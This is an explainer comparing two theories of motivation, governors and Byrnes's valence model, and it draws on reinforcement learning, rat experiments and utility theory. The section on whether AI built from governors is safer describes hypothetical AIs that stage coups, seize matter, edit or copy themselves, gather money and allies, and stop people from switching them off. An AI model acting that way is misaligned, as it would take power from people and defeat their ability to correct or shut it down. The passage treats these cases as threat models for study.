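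### Relief, a skipped drink and a night in

Byrnes agrees that people have innate drives and that feedback loops matter, but he thinks the brain also has a general value function. In his view, this function assigns value to expected consequences as much as to actions. A cold mouse that considers pressing the red lever expects relief from the cold. Relief has been good in the past, so pressing the lever seems good. A hot mouse expects no relief from the same lever. The value of pressing the lever therefore depends on the state of the mouse's body, even though a single value function assigns it.

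He cites research by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in support. The lecture slides *interface problem experience* quote a 1994 passage in which Dickinson and Balleine wrote that hunger doesn't directly determine how much an animal values a goal. The animal has to learn how much a food is worth to it when hungry by experiencing that food while hungry. This fits Byrnes's view that a learned expectation comes between the need and the choice. But it would also fit a hunger governor that learned about foods only while it had an error to correct, so the finding doesn't show which of the two designs is right.

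Byrnes also says he sometimes doesn't drink water because he would need the toilet later. He asks whether the governor for needing the toilet is supposed to predict this, since its error is zero at the time and it should be inactive. He adds that he may have misunderstood the theory, and to some extent he has, because Slime Mold Time Mold explicitly let governors vote against actions that would increase their errors later. For example, the pain governor can vote against touching a hot stove before anything hurts.

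The drink is a harder case than the stove. Suppose somebody turns down a bottle of water before a long coach journey. Predicting the problem requires knowing how long the journey takes and whether the coach has a toilet. Slime Mold Time Mold say that governors have a model of the world, but if each has its own, the bladder governor's model has to include coaches. Sharing one model would be much more efficient. Relatedly, Byrnes says that people know many things that aren't tied to any particular governor, such as how to spell words.

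With a shared model, the brain would imagine a plan and its consequences, and each governor would then assess them for its own variable. This is close to Byrnes's theory, in which many learned predictors assess the same thought. The main remaining difference is that in his theory the brain also learns a general value.

Slime Mold Time Mold and Byrnes also disagree about inaction. Slime Mold Time Mold think the mind contains a gate that treats votes below some threshold as zero. Without it, they argue, a person would leave the house for a meal whenever they were slightly hungry, and would constantly take a sweater off and put it back on. Byrnes replied with the example of choosing between a meal out and an evening of television. Staying in is itself a plan, so it can win without a gate when hunger is slight.

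The two explanations make different predictions about food within reach. Suppose slight hunger is worth 10 votes, the gate is set at 20, and the effort of going out subtracts 15. Under both explanations, the person stays at home. If there is a bowl of nuts on the sofa, however, the effort of eating one subtracts perhaps 1. On Byrnes's account, eating a nut scores 10 − 1 = 9, and the person eats it unless something better is available. With the gate, hunger still has only 10 votes, so it doesn't make the person eat. People do nibble when they are barely hungry, which favours Byrnes, although they may do it because they like nuts.

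The rule about winning margins also fits the evidence poorly. In Slime Mold Time Mold's example, running for the bus beats drinking coffee by only 152 votes to 151, so the person stands still and misses the bus. The mice that Richman and colleagues made both hungry and thirsty mostly repeated their last choice when the two needs were nearly equal, rather than stalling.

A New Year's resolution to go to the gym is hard to explain in a theory without a general value, because no governor exists for resolutions. Slime Mold Time Mold say this is why resolutions are hard to keep. They suggest that the votes for going come either from a weak executive function, which supplies only a few, or from social governors, such as those for status and shame. If they come from social governors, telling friends about the resolution should help. Byrnes thinks this second suggestion is on the right track, and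 regards willpower as an illusion produced by innate drives and learning.

### Many learners and one sum

Machine-learning researchers have built agents that keep separate accounts. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an agent made of simpler sub-agents, each with its own reward and its own learning process. Each sub-agent estimates the value (Q-value) of every possible action, counting only its own reward. An arbitrator adds up the estimates for each action and picks the action with the largest sum.

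Summing the sub-agents' values for each action has an advantage over letting each sub-agent recommend one action. Suppose one sub-agent gives three actions values of 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. They would recommend the first and last actions, but the middle action has the highest sum, 18.

The sums can be badly wrong, however, if each sub-agent learns as though it were in charge. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is and take something worth 6 to drive A and 6 to drive B, or go to a crossroads, where it can take only one of two roads. One road leads to something worth 10 to A and nothing to B, and the other to something worth 10 to B and nothing to A.

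| | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the crossroads | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Stay | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

With ordinary Q-learning, each sub-agent values the crossroads as if the agent will then take the road that is best for that sub-agent, so both estimates are 10. These add up to 20, so the agent goes to the crossroads, but it gets only 10 there, when it could have had 12 by staying.

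*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) traces this mistake to the order of two operations. The arbitrator should add up the sub-agents' values for each road and then take the larger total, which is 10. Instead, it takes each sub-agent's maximum first and then adds those up, which gives 20. The two answers differ only when the sub-agents favour different roads.

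The problem gets worse if the agent can wait at the crossroads. Suppose that it discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. Waiting one step is worth 9 to A and 9 to B, because each value is calculated as if the agent will take that drive's own road next. The sum is 18, while either road scores only 10, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same at every step, so it waits forever. With two equal rewards, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, which is stuck between two equal options, but they point out that adding some randomness wouldn't help the agent, because waiting scores higher than either road.

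They also describe an agent standing against a wall with three pieces of fruit around it, where each step towards one piece takes it further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking into the wall scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 and stepping towards a fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³, about 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. With a factor of 0.4, the scores are 0.48 and about 0.53, so it goes to get some fruit. Lowering the discount factor can therefore free the agent, but the agent then gives less weight to distant rewards.

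### Learning from what the whole agent does

The problem can be fixed by having each sub-agent learn from the action that the whole agent actually takes next, as a method called Sarsa does. If the agent always takes A's road at the crossroads, A's estimate stays at 10 and B's falls to 0. If it takes each road half the time, both estimates settle at 5. The sum is 10 either way, so the agent correctly stays where it is for 12. Russell and Zimdars report that the whole agent reaches the best possible policy if its sub-agents use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

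Laroche and colleagues prove a more exact result for sub-agents that can all see the whole situation. If each one learns from the action with the highest sum, their estimates always add up to what a single Q-learner would have learned from the combined reward. Suppose that A values an action at 4 and B values it at 3, so the sum is 7. The agent takes the action, which gives A a reward of 1 and B nothing, and the best next action is worth 5 to A and 2 to B. If they move their estimates a tenth of the way towards the new result, and nothing is discounted, then

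A: 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 5 − 4) = 4.2

B: 3 + 0.1 × (0 + 2 − 3) = 2.9

single learner: 7 + 0.1 × (1 + 7 − 7) = 7.1.

The two separate estimates also add up to 7.1, so an observer who saw only the totals couldn't tell which kind of agent had produced them.

The guarantee fails if the sub-agents see only part of the situation, because they then have to guess what the whole agent will do. This limitation matters because one of the design's main attractions is that each sub-agent can ignore most of the situation. Laroche and colleagues say their method still settled on stable estimates in every experiment they ran.

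Laroche and colleagues tested it on a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves around a maze with 76 positions, earns 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 when one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. The game has about 10²⁸ possible situations, far too many for a table. They gave each possible fruit its own sub-agent, which tracked only the player's position and whether the fruit was still there, or 76 × 2 = 152 situations.

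A single neural network trained on the whole game finished far below the best possible score and sometimes hit ghosts. Sub-agents that each learned as though they alone controlled the player also did badly with a discount factor of 0.9. The player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, the same design played almost perfectly. The repaired design did about as well with a factor of 0.9, and it did much better than the 0.4 version when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards.

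They also tried sub-agents that assumed the player would move at random. The sums are consistent because all the sub-agents make the same assumption, but the agent becomes too cautious. It would avoid crossing a bridge, for example, because random moves might make it fall off. In the maze, it avoided distant ghosts so much that it rarely finished the fruit.

The comparison with a single network was uneven, because the experimenters specified which part of the game mattered to each sub-agent, while the single network had to learn this. But in a separate experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained the same network on different targets with only 1,000 examples. It learned to collect fruit better from the separate drives' values than from the true value of the whole situation, even though the true values would have led to better play if learned perfectly. So separate accounts can make learning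 easier even when they describe the agent's prospects less accurately.

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (PNAS, 2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared simulated agents on a problem closer to the one that governors face: keeping several bodily variables near their set points. Agents with a separate learner for each need coped better with changing surroundings, and with larger numbers of needs, than agents that learned from one overall measure of success. They also explored more, without an extra rule to make them explore. These results suggest why evolution might have kept drives separate, but a simulation can't establish that animals' brains are organised this way.

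### A tally that no single reward trained

Slime Mold Time Mold's governors produce a number of votes for each action, and Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator works out a sum for each action. In both designs, the agent compares its options by these totals when it decides, so they are choice signals. (There may be several tallies at once, since Slime Mold Time Mold allow a person to chew and drive at the same time.)

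The votes also have a common scale. Slime Mold Time Mold explain differences in personality partly by the weights of people's governors. A fear governor with double the normal weight casts twice as many votes, which makes the person very cowardly. This makes sense only if a vote from fear can cancel a vote from hunger. Two votes for hot chocolate therefore equal two votes for high fives, even though Slime Mold Time Mold deny that 2 points from hot chocolate equal 2 points from high fives. They could avoid a common scale by counting only how each governor ranks the actions, but then the vote could favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

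These designs do not train the whole agent on one signal. An observer could add up the sub-agents' rewards and describe the whole agent as maximising the total, but no part of the agent has to receive that total. This is a partial answer to Byrnes's remark that he had heard of no sensible alternative to a single reward signal for choosing between the couch and the gym, because separate rewards can train separate accounts and the agent can still weigh everything in one sum before it acts.

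The separate accounts also contain information that the sum loses. Suppose the gym is worth 8 for health and 2 for company, and the café is worth 3 for health and 6 for company. The totals are 10 and 9, so the person goes to the gym. If a lonely week doubles the weight of company, the totals become 12 and 15, so the person goes to the café. A learner that had stored only the 10 and the 9 couldn't make this adjustment without more information. The new totals may be slightly off at first, since the values in each account were estimated on the assumption that the person would go on behaving as before, but they are a much better starting point than the old ones.

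### Would an AI made of governors be safer?

Slime Mold Time Mold think that AI developers should use governors instead of reward functions, partly because developers rarely manage to specify the goal they have in mind. An AI rewarded for designing fast creatures designed very tall ones, which reached high speeds by falling over. If developers instead train an agent by approving and disapproving of what it does, they won't know exactly what goal it has learned.

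Their main worry is that no amount of reward is enough for an agent that maximises it. If the US Postal Service built an AI that earned reward for each package it delivered, the AI would try to deliver as many packages as possible by any means, and they think this would probably kill everyone. An AI that minimised delivery times might stage a coup to stop people from sending packages, but after that it would have nothing to do. They compare that AI to a person lying on a beach in Tahiti with a drink, whose errors are all at zero.

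Slime Mold Time Mold accept that such an AI could still be dangerous, as Hitler was even though he had governors like everyone else. They also warn against giving a governor a rate of change to control. If a greenhouse AI had to double the number of plants every week, each plant would have to become about 4.5 quadrillion within a year. A commenter raised a more basic objection. An AI that wanted no packages to be late could try to control as much matter as possible to make sure nobody ever sent a package again.

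Byrnes replies that the difference between maximising and minimising is irrelevant, because maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. This is correct, but it also means that a reward maximiser can run out of reward to gain. A thermostat rewarded with minus the room's distance from 22°C would be a reward maximiser, and it would have nothing left to gain once the room reached 22°C. The important difference is between goals that have a stopping point, such as putting three paperclips in a bin, and goals that don't, such as making as much money as possible.

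Slime Mold Time Mold could accept this and recommend goals that an AI can finish. Byrnes answers that many people want AI that can make a billion dollars by creative planning, and are trying to build it. A company whose AI stops when things are good enough may lose to a competitor whose AI doesn't. Designers might also give an AI an open-ended goal by accident. And a merely lazy AI might remove the laziness from its own code, or make a copy of itself without it, since that would take little effort and produce slightly better results by its own standards.

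The remaining dispute is about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money, power and their own survival. Slime Mold Time Mold say that people and animals don't spend all their free time gathering power, and people often watch television instead. They conclude that a governor supports gathering power mainly when the agent lacks the means to correct that governor's error.

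Byrnes imagines Joe, an ambitious man with two young children. A mob boss makes a credible threat to murder the children in exactly ten years. Joe will try to make money for security guards, befriend the police chief and stay alive until that day. He will also avoid anything that might make him care less, including Buddhist enlightenment. Byrnes thinks most people don't seek power aggressively because they have social and moral drives to follow norms and fit in, and an AI might not have those drives.

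Joe is a problem for Slime Mold Time Mold because their governors can look ahead. Without this ability, their theory couldn't explain why someone turns down a drink before a coach journey. But a governor that can respond to an error expected in four hours could, with a good enough model of the world, respond to one expected in ten years. An AI that minimised late packages and planned that far ahead would have the same reasons as Joe to gather money and allies, and to stop anyone from switching it off.

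## One verdict on each thought: Byrnes's model

In Byrnes's theory of the brain, unlike the theory of governors, a single signal called the valence determines whether a person keeps or drops their current thought. Byrnes presents the theory as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists, and he revises it often. In 2024 he deleted a passage about the wiring between the cortex and the basal ganglia because it was "mostly wrong".

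### From a thought to a verdict

Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is doing at a given moment. It could be a plan, a memory, a perception or a mixture. What the person sees and knows limits which thoughts are possible. Someone at a desk can imagine a cat on it but can't see one that isn't there. The cortex could form many thoughts within those limits, and it settles on one, such as "I'm going to the gym".

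Perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors then score the thought by forecasting such things as a sweet taste, pain, goosebumps and tears. If the person thinks of eating a sweet right now, the forecast for a sweet taste rises before they move. Byrnes can bring himself to tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, because one of his predictors has learned that this thought leads to crying. He places the predictors mainly in the striatum, the amygdala and the nearby lateral septum.

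The scores go to the hypothalamus and the brainstem, where genes specify most of the wiring. Evolution could prepare these circuits for a fixed list of forecasts, and the predictors turn any thought, however new, into scores on that list. The circuits can therefore respond to thoughts about gyms or television, which evolution couldn't have prepared them for because each person learns those concepts from scratch. They combine the scores with information about the body, such as hunger or injury. They then release hormones, trigger some movements, and produce a single valence for the thought.

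If the valence is positive, the thought stays, grows stronger, and can move the muscles or lead to further thoughts about how to carry it out. If the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and forms another.

Both the predictors and the cortex learn from the results. If a plan scored high for food but no food came, the food predictor lowers its score for similar plans. The cortex learns to form thoughts that get a positive valence. One reader asked why the brain would need separate systems for producing and judging plans. Byrnes answered that a single learning process could raise its own scores more easily than it could improve its plans, so it would soon give every plan a perfect score. This is a good engineering argument for separating the two, but it doesn't show where in the brain the judging happens.

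Experiments on rodents support part of this picture by showing that the hypothalamus contains circuits for particular drives. Researchers have found small groups of cells there that control aggression and parenting, and a circuit that tracks how long an animal has gone without a companion's touch. The hunger neurons that Betley studies are in the hypothalamus too. Byrnes conjectures that these circuits also read a list of learned forecasts and merge them into one valence. This would be very hard to check in people, because the relevant clusters of cells are too small for brain scanners to pick out.

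### The learned guess

One of the predictors forecasts the valence itself. It predicts how good a thought is from the valences of similar past thoughts. Byrnes estimates that in rodents this predictor takes up about a fifth of the striatum and related structures, while each of the others takes up a tiny fraction of one per cent.

Much of the time, the hardwired circuits pass this guess on unchanged, and it becomes the actual valence. When a reader asked whether all the information that guides the person's thinking in those cases comes from the learned parts of the brain, Byrnes said that it basically does. So when a person considers going to the gym, the verdict may be a learned guess that merely passes through the hypothalamus. The innate drives would have influenced that guess earlier, by shaping the experiences behind it.

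At other times the circuits override the guess. This can happen because something is affecting the body right now, as when a hungry person starts to eat, or because the other predictors forecast something that the body needs. Byrnes suspects that overriding is a matter of degree and that the valence may be a weighted average. Suppose the guess is −4, the circuits' own assessment is +6, and the guess gets a quarter of the weight. Then

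valence = 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 6 = 3.5.

The guess usually becomes the verdict, so comparing the two does little to correct the guess. It changes when the circuits override it, and it also moves towards the valence of whatever tends to come next. If opening a social media site often leads to a pleasing notification, opening the site becomes appealing. What comes next can also be another thought. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes describes a person who keeps switching between the thought of keeping a New Year's resolution and the thought of a loud, cold gym. Over time, the resolution becomes a little less motivating and the noise a little less off-putting.

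### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The best evidence that something can override a learned value comes from rats. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) repeatedly extended a metal lever from the wall, with a sound, and then delivered a salt solution into the rat's mouth through a tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which was followed by sugar, and mostly ignored a third, which was followed by nothing.

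After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever came out without any solution. The rats went to it the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable.

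The solution had always tasted disgusting to the rats, so they couldn't have learned a new value for the lever from experience. When the experimenters gave them the solution later that day, they mostly showed signs of pleasure. Days later, once their salt levels were back to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

The experiment was small, with about a dozen rats in the main tests, but the change was large and occurred in essentially all of them. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made rats more easily attracted to any metal lever. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third lever became no more attractive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar results from earlier experiments, in which rats short of salt drank sour or bitter liquids that had once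 been paired with salt, even if they had never tasted salt while deprived of it.

On Byrnes's account, the learned guess for the lever was still negative, because everything that had followed the lever had been bad. But another predictor was forecasting a salty taste, as it had throughout training. The hardwired circuits contain an innate rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. These circuits combined the forecast with the state of the body and overrode the guess.

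Robinson and Berridge explain the result more simply. They think the brain recalculates how much the animal wants something at each encounter, by combining what it has learned about the cue with the animal's current state. They also measured a protein that marks recently active neurons, and found that the lever and the salt shortage together raised activity more than the shortage alone did, both in parts of the striatum and in a midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. This is evidence that the brain combines the cue with the need, but not that a circuit in the hypothalamus overrules a guess from the striatum.

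Recordings from dopamine neurons show a similar reversal for the taste itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that these neurons were less active than usual when normal rats tasted salt. In rats short of salt, they responded more strongly to it than they had to sugar. Byrnes could cite this as a verdict that depends on the body's needs. But *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such responses by adding a measure of distance from a set point to an ordinary reinforcement learner, much as Keramati and Gutkin do. The salt experiments therefore rule out the idea that the brain stores one fixed value for each cue, but they are consistent with several other theories.

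Byrnes also has to explain why rats sometimes fail to take a need into account. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters later tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

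Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. In the salt experiment, the solution came as soon as the lever went back into the wall. To get sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily events fade within seconds when there is a delay or a distraction, while the learned guess of valence reaches much further ahead. If so, a thirsty rat at the lever had no strong forecast of drinking for its hardwired circuits to respond to.

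A result Balleine reported in 1992 fits Byrnes's proposal about fading. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but rarely opened the flap to reach the food, so fullness affected only the step closest to the food. The smell of food behind the flap might also explain this, though Byrnes reports that a later, more systematic experiment found the same effect of distance. His proposal is still a hypothesis that he fitted to results he already knew.

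If Byrnes is right, the hardwired circuits can do little directly to motivate a person on the sofa to go to the gym. The health benefits are months away, so the person has to rely on the learned guess.

### Television, then the gym

Byrnes argues that a person can't fully think about watching television and going to the gym at the same moment, because the two thoughts are different patterns of activity across the same neurons. He concludes that the brain has to consider them one after the other. He cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007), in which activity in the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze represented one route and then the other. These recordings support the idea that animals consider options in turn, but not the idea that a single score decides between them.

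Some competition happens earlier, while a thought is forming. Byrnes accepts Guyenet's account of regions that bid in parallel. When a reader asked how that could fit with thoughts that come one at a time, Byrnes replied that weak activity for several options can coexist in small patches of cortex until one spreads and takes over, in perhaps a tenth of a second. An option that loses at this stage never becomes a full thought, so it never gets a verdict.

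Suppose a person is watching television, and the thought of continuing has a valence of +2 (all figures here are invented). Going to the gym has three aspects, with valences of −3 for the effort, −4 for the noise and cold, and +6 for being fit. The valence of each thought about the gym is an average of these three numbers, weighted by how much attention each aspect gets in that thought.

| Thought | Effort | Noise and cold | Being fit | Valence |
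|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the gym" | 50% | 50% | 0% | −3.5 |
| "Go to the gym, so that I get fit" | 20% | 10% | 70% | 3.2 |
| "Go to that freezing gym to get fit" | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.2 |

If "go to the gym" comes to mind, its valence is −3.5, so the cortex drops it and the thought of television returns. If the person then thinks "go to the gym, so that I get fit", the valence is 3.2, which is higher than television's, so the thought stays and the person starts looking for their shoes.

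It is less clear whether the brain would keep the thought of the freezing gym. Byrnes often says that the brain keeps positive thoughts and discards negative ones, and by that rule it would keep this one, which has a valence of 0.2. In his fuller account, the brain implicitly compares a new thought with the one before it and drops the new one if it is worse. The thought of television scores 2, so the brain drops the thought of the gym and the person stays on the sofa.

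Byrnes used the phrase about getting fit in reply to a reader who wondered whether his craving for chocolate and his feeling that he should abstain came from separate value systems. Byrnes said that the brain rewards thoughts and plans as well as actions. When someone thinks of going to the gym to get fit, the benefit is already part of the thought and counts immediately, so they don't have to put up with an unrewarding thought now for a reward later.

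Valence therefore belongs to particular thoughts about going to the gym, not to going itself. A person might say yes to "let's go and get fit" and no to "fancy that freezing gym?", even with the same drives and beliefs, though both invitations propose the same evening. Preferences could also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which matters for whether the signal can be a utility function.

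The same flexibility makes the theory hard to test. If a person goes to the gym, we can say they were attending to fitness, but if they had stayed at home, we could have said they were attending to the cold. Byrnes even says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. He thinks anyone who remembers doing something that felt purely negative is using the word "valence" differently.

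A reader asked whether valence is an abstraction, as fitness is in evolutionary theory, or something specific in the brain. Byrnes answered that it is close to a literal signal that neurons carry along particular known fibres. He thinks that in much simpler animals it is basically the combined activity of a population of dopamine neurons, and that this is roughly true in mammals too, with many qualifications. The theory is therefore not a tautology, because recordings could show that no such signal exists. Another commenter, who had spent a career studying dopamine and thought the theory was right, said the evidence doesn't yet firmly establish that dopamine signals valence.

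### Judging the gym better and watching television

People sometimes watch television even though they have concluded that they ought to go to the gym. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard modern account of such cases in his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" He defined weakness of will as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. This is puzzling because two plausible principles seem to rule it out. The first is that people most want to do what they judge to be better, and the second is that they do what they most want to do if they are free to.

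Davidson kept both principles. He distinguished between judging that the gym is better in light of all one's reasons and judging outright that it is better. The person on the sofa thinks that their reasons as a whole favour the gym, but their outright judgement, which goes with action, favours television. Davidson considered this irrational but not contradictory.

Byrnes's model gives a reason to give up the principle that people most want what they judge to be better. Judging and acting involve different thoughts, and each has its own valence. "The gym would be better for me" is pleasant to think because it brings to mind health and self-respect, and thinking it takes no effort. "I'm getting up to find my shoes" brings to mind the effort of going. So a person can sincerely believe the gym would be better and still drop the thought of getting up.

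Byrnes gives a similar explanation of why people don't live up to the values they profess. When a smoker says "I'm going to quit", the valence of saying so depends largely on how they will look to the listener and to themselves, because the cigarettes they will have to refuse are still some way off. The smoker can therefore be entirely sincere and smoke the next day.

The phrase "all things considered" can be confusing here because Byrnes applies it to valence and Davidson to a person's judgement. Valence reflects everything in the current thought, along with the state of the body. But a person may know ten reasons for going to the gym and be thinking only of the cold, in which case the valence leaves those reasons out. Valence therefore measures how motivating a thought is, which is different from a considered judgement about what would be best. On Byrnes's view, a considered judgement takes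 a series of thoughts, each with its own snap verdict, and the last thought needn't be the one that gets the person to go to the gym.

Valence is also different from pleasure. Someone who is cold may go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb. The thought of fetching it motivates them because it includes being warm.

### Willpower without an inner agent

In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes tries to explain willpower without assuming that somebody exercises it. His example is a person who wants to get out of bed but can't leave the soft pillow. The thought of the pillow has positive valence, and so does the thought "myself getting up and catching the train". Either thought can prompt the person to look for ways to make it come true.

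According to Byrnes, the difference between the two thoughts is that one is about oneself and the other is about a pillow. People usually describe the conflict as a struggle between a self that wants to get up and an urge that holds it back, but *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* (2024) argues that the inner agent that seems to do the wanting doesn't correspond to anything real.

The contest is still uneven, because elaborate plans for managing one's own behaviour require thinking about oneself, and that tends to spoil a plan one would be ashamed of. For example, someone trying to give up smoking might think of driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke would weaken their resolve. Planning this means picturing themselves undermining their own commitment, which is unpleasant, so they are likely to drop the plan. The person in bed has no such difficulty in promising themselves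 a coffee at the station if they get up now.

Byrnes describes willpower as the simplest plan of this sort. The person deliberately keeps their attention on the thought of getting up, so that thoughts of the pillow can't displace it. To explain why this doesn't always work, he proposes an innate drive against controlling one's attention. The harder a person concentrates, the more this drive lowers the valence of what they are thinking.

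Suppose the thought of getting up has a valence of 3 and each unit of concentration lowers it by 1. If two units are enough to keep the pillow out of mind, the valence is still 1 and the person gets up. If the pillow is so comfortable that it takes four, the valence falls to −1, the cortex drops the thought, and the person stays in bed. With fewer than four units, the pillow comes back to mind and the person stays in bed too.

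Byrnes argues that such a drive would have been useful in evolution because stray thoughts are sometimes valuable, and concentrating shuts them out. He doubts that it exists to save energy, since the whole brain uses about 20 watts, while running can take 800. But he doesn't know of any experiment that has looked for the drive, and the main support for it is that concentrating feels tiring.

Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, treats willpower as a more serious puzzle. A person who resists temptation seems to want most of all to give in and also most of all to resist, which looks impossible. He answers that the mind is divided. Byrnes's model needs only one system of motivation, because the temptation can win in one thought and the resolution in the next. This explains wavering well, but it less obviously explains a smoker who craves a cigarette intensely at the moment of refusing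 it. Byrnes could reply that the craving and the refusal alternate too quickly for the smoker to notice, and we can't tell by introspection alone whether they do.

### Hundreds of predictors and one valence

Byrnes's model has many outputs, and valence is only one of them. The same thought can cause tears, goosebumps and a release of the stress hormone cortisol, each controlled separately. The hardwired circuits may override the prediction for goosebumps while passing on the guess of valence unchanged. Byrnes also thinks the brain has several narrower reinforcement learning systems with their own rewards. He believes one of them learns to make movements smooth and efficient once the main system has determined what the person is trying to do.

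Only the valence of the current thought has to be a single value, and even that doesn't fully control what a person thinks about. An itch or an anxious worry can stay in mind even though its valence is strongly negative. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that can hold a thought in place.

Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's desire to eat and desire for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives, although the desire for freedom comes from social drives and takes much more learning. He therefore rejects reading the model as a contest between two agents, with a person's ideals in the cortex and their urges in the hypothalamus. A cortex with no innate drives could predict what would happen but would have no reason to prefer anything. He compares such a cortex to MuZero, a program that learns to play games, which would make random moves forever if its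 reward were always zero.

### Do the parts of a thought add up?

In the table of thoughts about the gym, each thought's valence was a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Byrnes proposes this as a simple, roughly correct model. For example, the valence of imagining a teddy bear on one's bed would combine the valences of that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things.

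Byrnes raises an apparent counterexample. People like the thought that something they dislike is about to end, even though the disliked thing is part of that thought. Suppose the gym's loud music is worth −4 and the idea of something stopping is worth 1. The thought "the music is about to stop" should then be worth −3, but it comes as a relief. Byrnes answers that music that is about to stop is a separate concept, with a positive valence that adds to the total.

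One unconvinced reader objected that Byrnes had introduced the new concepts after the fact to save the model, and had given little reason to think that suitable ones would always exist. Byrnes agreed that the reader had every right to be sceptical, since he had deliberately not explained or justified the claim. He suggested that a weaker version, in which valence is approximately additive in some circumstances, would be enough for his purposes. He said that he didn't know the details and wouldn't publish them if he did, because he thought they would do far more to help people build artificial general intelligence than to make it safe.

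The reader's objection is a good one, because a theorist who can add a concept whenever the sum comes out wrong can make the sum fit anything. For example, adding a concept worth 7 turns the −3 for the music into 4. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to identify the parts of a thought independently, measure the valence of each, and predict the valence of a combination the person had never considered.

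The rest of the model could still be right if the valence of a thought isn't the sum of the valences of its parts. The brain might work out the valence of the whole thought in some other way and still drop the thoughts that score badly. But the model could then explain a person's response to "go to the gym, so that I get fit" only after the fact, because nobody could predict that response from their feelings about effort, noise and fitness.

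## Is the signal a utility function?

Valence belongs to thoughts, while a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. A person could therefore have a single choice signal and still make choices that no utility function fits. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which conditions a person's preferences must meet for a utility function to fit them.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

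Their theorem is about a person who compares gambles as well as outcomes. One gamble might be a 70% chance of an evening at the gym and a 30% chance of an evening washing up. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain with apples, bananas and chocolate. For the evening at home, they are:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
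- **Transitivity:** if the person likes the gym at least as much as television, and television at least as much as washing up, they like the gym at least as much as washing up.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers the gym to television, they also prefer a gamble between the gym and washing up to a gamble between television and washing up at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if television falls between the gym and washing up, some gamble between the gym and washing up is exactly as good as television.

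A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from continuity. If the gym is worth 1 and washing up 0, and the person is indifferent between television and the 70% gamble, then television is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. We can then use these numbers to predict other choices. For example, the person should prefer television to a coin toss between the gym and washing up, which is worth only 0.5. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 20, 17 and 10 would work as well as 1, 0.7 and 0.

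The philosopher Edward Elliott explains the standard theorem in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*. If someone's preferences obey the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. Like the flatmate's record, this describes her consistent choices from outside, and it doesn't show that her brain contains any of the numbers.

A utility function is also easy to find if the observer can choose what counts as an outcome after seeing the behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that, for any fixed way of behaving, a designer can write a reward function that gives +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for every other action. Such a function would exist even for somebody who walked to the door and back all evening. But it only repeats what the person did, so the theorem is informative only if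 the observer chooses the outcomes in advance.

### Three sets of plates

Byrnes gives an example of how a person's preferences could be circular. The person has won a prize and can have (A) five lovely plates, (B) five lovely plates and ten ugly ones, or (C) five okay plates. Suppose a lovely plate scores 6 for looks, an okay plate 4, and an ugly plate 1.

| Offer | What the person thinks about | Scores | Choice |
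|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | how many plates they get | 5 and 15 | B |
| B or C | how nice the set is on average | 2.7 and 4 | C |
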